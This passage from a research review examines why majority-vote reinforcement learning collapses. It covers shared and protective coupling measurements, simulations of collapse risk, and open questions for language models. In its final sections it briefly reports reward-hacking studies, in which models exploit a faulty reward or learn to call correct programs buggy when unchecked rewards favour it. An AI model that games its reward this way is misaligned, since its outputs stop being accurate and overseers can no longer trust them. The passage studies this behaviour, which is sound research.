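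Ding removed the shared direction by running the network twice on each problem, once with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracting one output from the other. This cancels anything that raises the output equally for all inputs. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding a trainable constant to the output. When the constant's effect was at least as strong as a problem's effect on its own output, 335 of 336 runs collapsed, and when it was about a third as strong, 132 of 168 collapsed.

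This version avoids collapse partly because swapping the halves always reverses its answer, so it can't answer + to every possible input. Restoring the shared direction is the more informative test, because it changes little else about the initial network and collapse becomes more frequent as the added effect gets stronger. Together, the experiments show that a shared route to one answer can cause collapse, but they don't confirm the formula for the critical number.

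*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) found a related effect without majority votes. A small Transformer was trained on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted responses were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16.0%, an increase within the variation between runs, but at three times the learning rate the share rose substantially in all ten runs. When each problem had separate parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

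This happens because training on every problem updates the same weights. Rewarding an answer on some problems makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes that less likely. Li and colleagues fixed the set of problems on which each wrong answer was rewarded. Under majority voting, that set can grow during training, because the shared answer is also rewarded on each new problem where it starts to win the vote.

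### Predicting collapse from the initial model

The theory suggests that a developer could estimate the risk before training by measuring the model's confidence on each problem and how an update for one problem changes the model's answers to the others. Neither measurement requires gold labels.

An update for one problem can also make the model surer of its different answers to other problems, for example by teaching it to carry out a common step more reliably. Ding calls this coupling protective, because it speeds up the separate sharpening and leaves the shared bias less time to grow. It replaces λ²NG with

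G × N × shared coupling / (own coupling + N × protective coupling)

where "own coupling" is the part of a problem's effect on its own logit that it doesn't share with other problems. As N grows, this approaches G times the ratio of shared to protective coupling. At an initial logit of 0.5, the shared coupling would have to be about five times as strong as the protective coupling to cause collapse at any size. With a ratio of four, no simulated run collapsed with up to 32,768 problems. Protection of this kind preserves the model's current answers, including the wrong ones.

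To test the method, Ding measured these quantities in each initial network and fed them into the simulation. Ding then used the simulation to predict whether most of the six runs would collapse for each of 154 combinations of network settings and training-set size. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%.

The simulation missed collapse in 43 cases and wrongly predicted it in one. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of collapse, but 71% of runs collapsed. For the more accurate ordinary network at the lowest temperature, G rounded to 0.000, which implies almost no growth of the shared bias, yet this network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

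In a random pair of one collapsed and one stable run, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk of collapse about 87% of the time. But much of this came from telling the networks without a shared direction apart from the ordinary ones. Among the ordinary networks, which are more like a language model, the predictions were right in 67% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 81%.

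One source of error is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling, measured relative to the problem's own coupling, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within the first pass. But the couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this doesn't explain their unexpected collapses. Ding suggests that some came from chance imbalances in small training sets, or from other shared patterns that move many answers at once without making them all the same. Such patterns also limited a proposed remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across a batch. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance.

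*SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when a model will start exploiting a faulty reward, gives a broader reason for caution. Even with the same initial model, changing the order of the training problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate could greatly change how the exploitation developed. The Model Collapse Step from He et al. was similarly sensitive to the training settings.

### What language models have yet to show

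Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is unknown how strong the shared and protective couplings are in one, whether they stay stable enough to be useful, and whether they would predict Qwen3-1.7B-Base's limit of between 128 and 512 problems.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* provides the closest evidence. In its experiments, blocking updates to the final-answer tokens, a plausible location for a shared bias, prevented collapse. Over ten passes of majority-vote training on 7,500 MATH problems, the accuracy of a stronger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%. This decline was far milder than the near-total failure of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Ding's theory would predict that difference if the larger model began with more confident answers. But all the runs used the same number of problems, and the paper doesn't measure the couplings.

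Wilson and Huang's early measurements of how errors align can't rule out a shared bias either.

Measuring couplings in larger models seems feasible. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured them in two models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters that judged whether programs were correct. Calling a program buggy earned a reward if the model gave a valid counterexample, while calling it correct earned a reward without any check. From gradients measured before reinforcement learning, they predicted that the models would start calling correct programs buggy once the reward for finding a bug exceeded about 2.2 times the reward for calling a program correct. At a ratio of 2, the models recognized correct programs about as often as before training, but at a ratio of 3 they did so only 45% and 52% of the time.

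That reward didn't depend on votes, and the models chose between two verdicts, which is simpler than solving a mathematics problem with thousands of possible answers. For a comparable test of Ding's theory, researchers would measure the couplings in a language model, predict its critical number of problems, and then train it on sets smaller and larger than that number. They could repeat the test with problems on which the model starts out more confident to see whether the critical number rises as the formula predicts.
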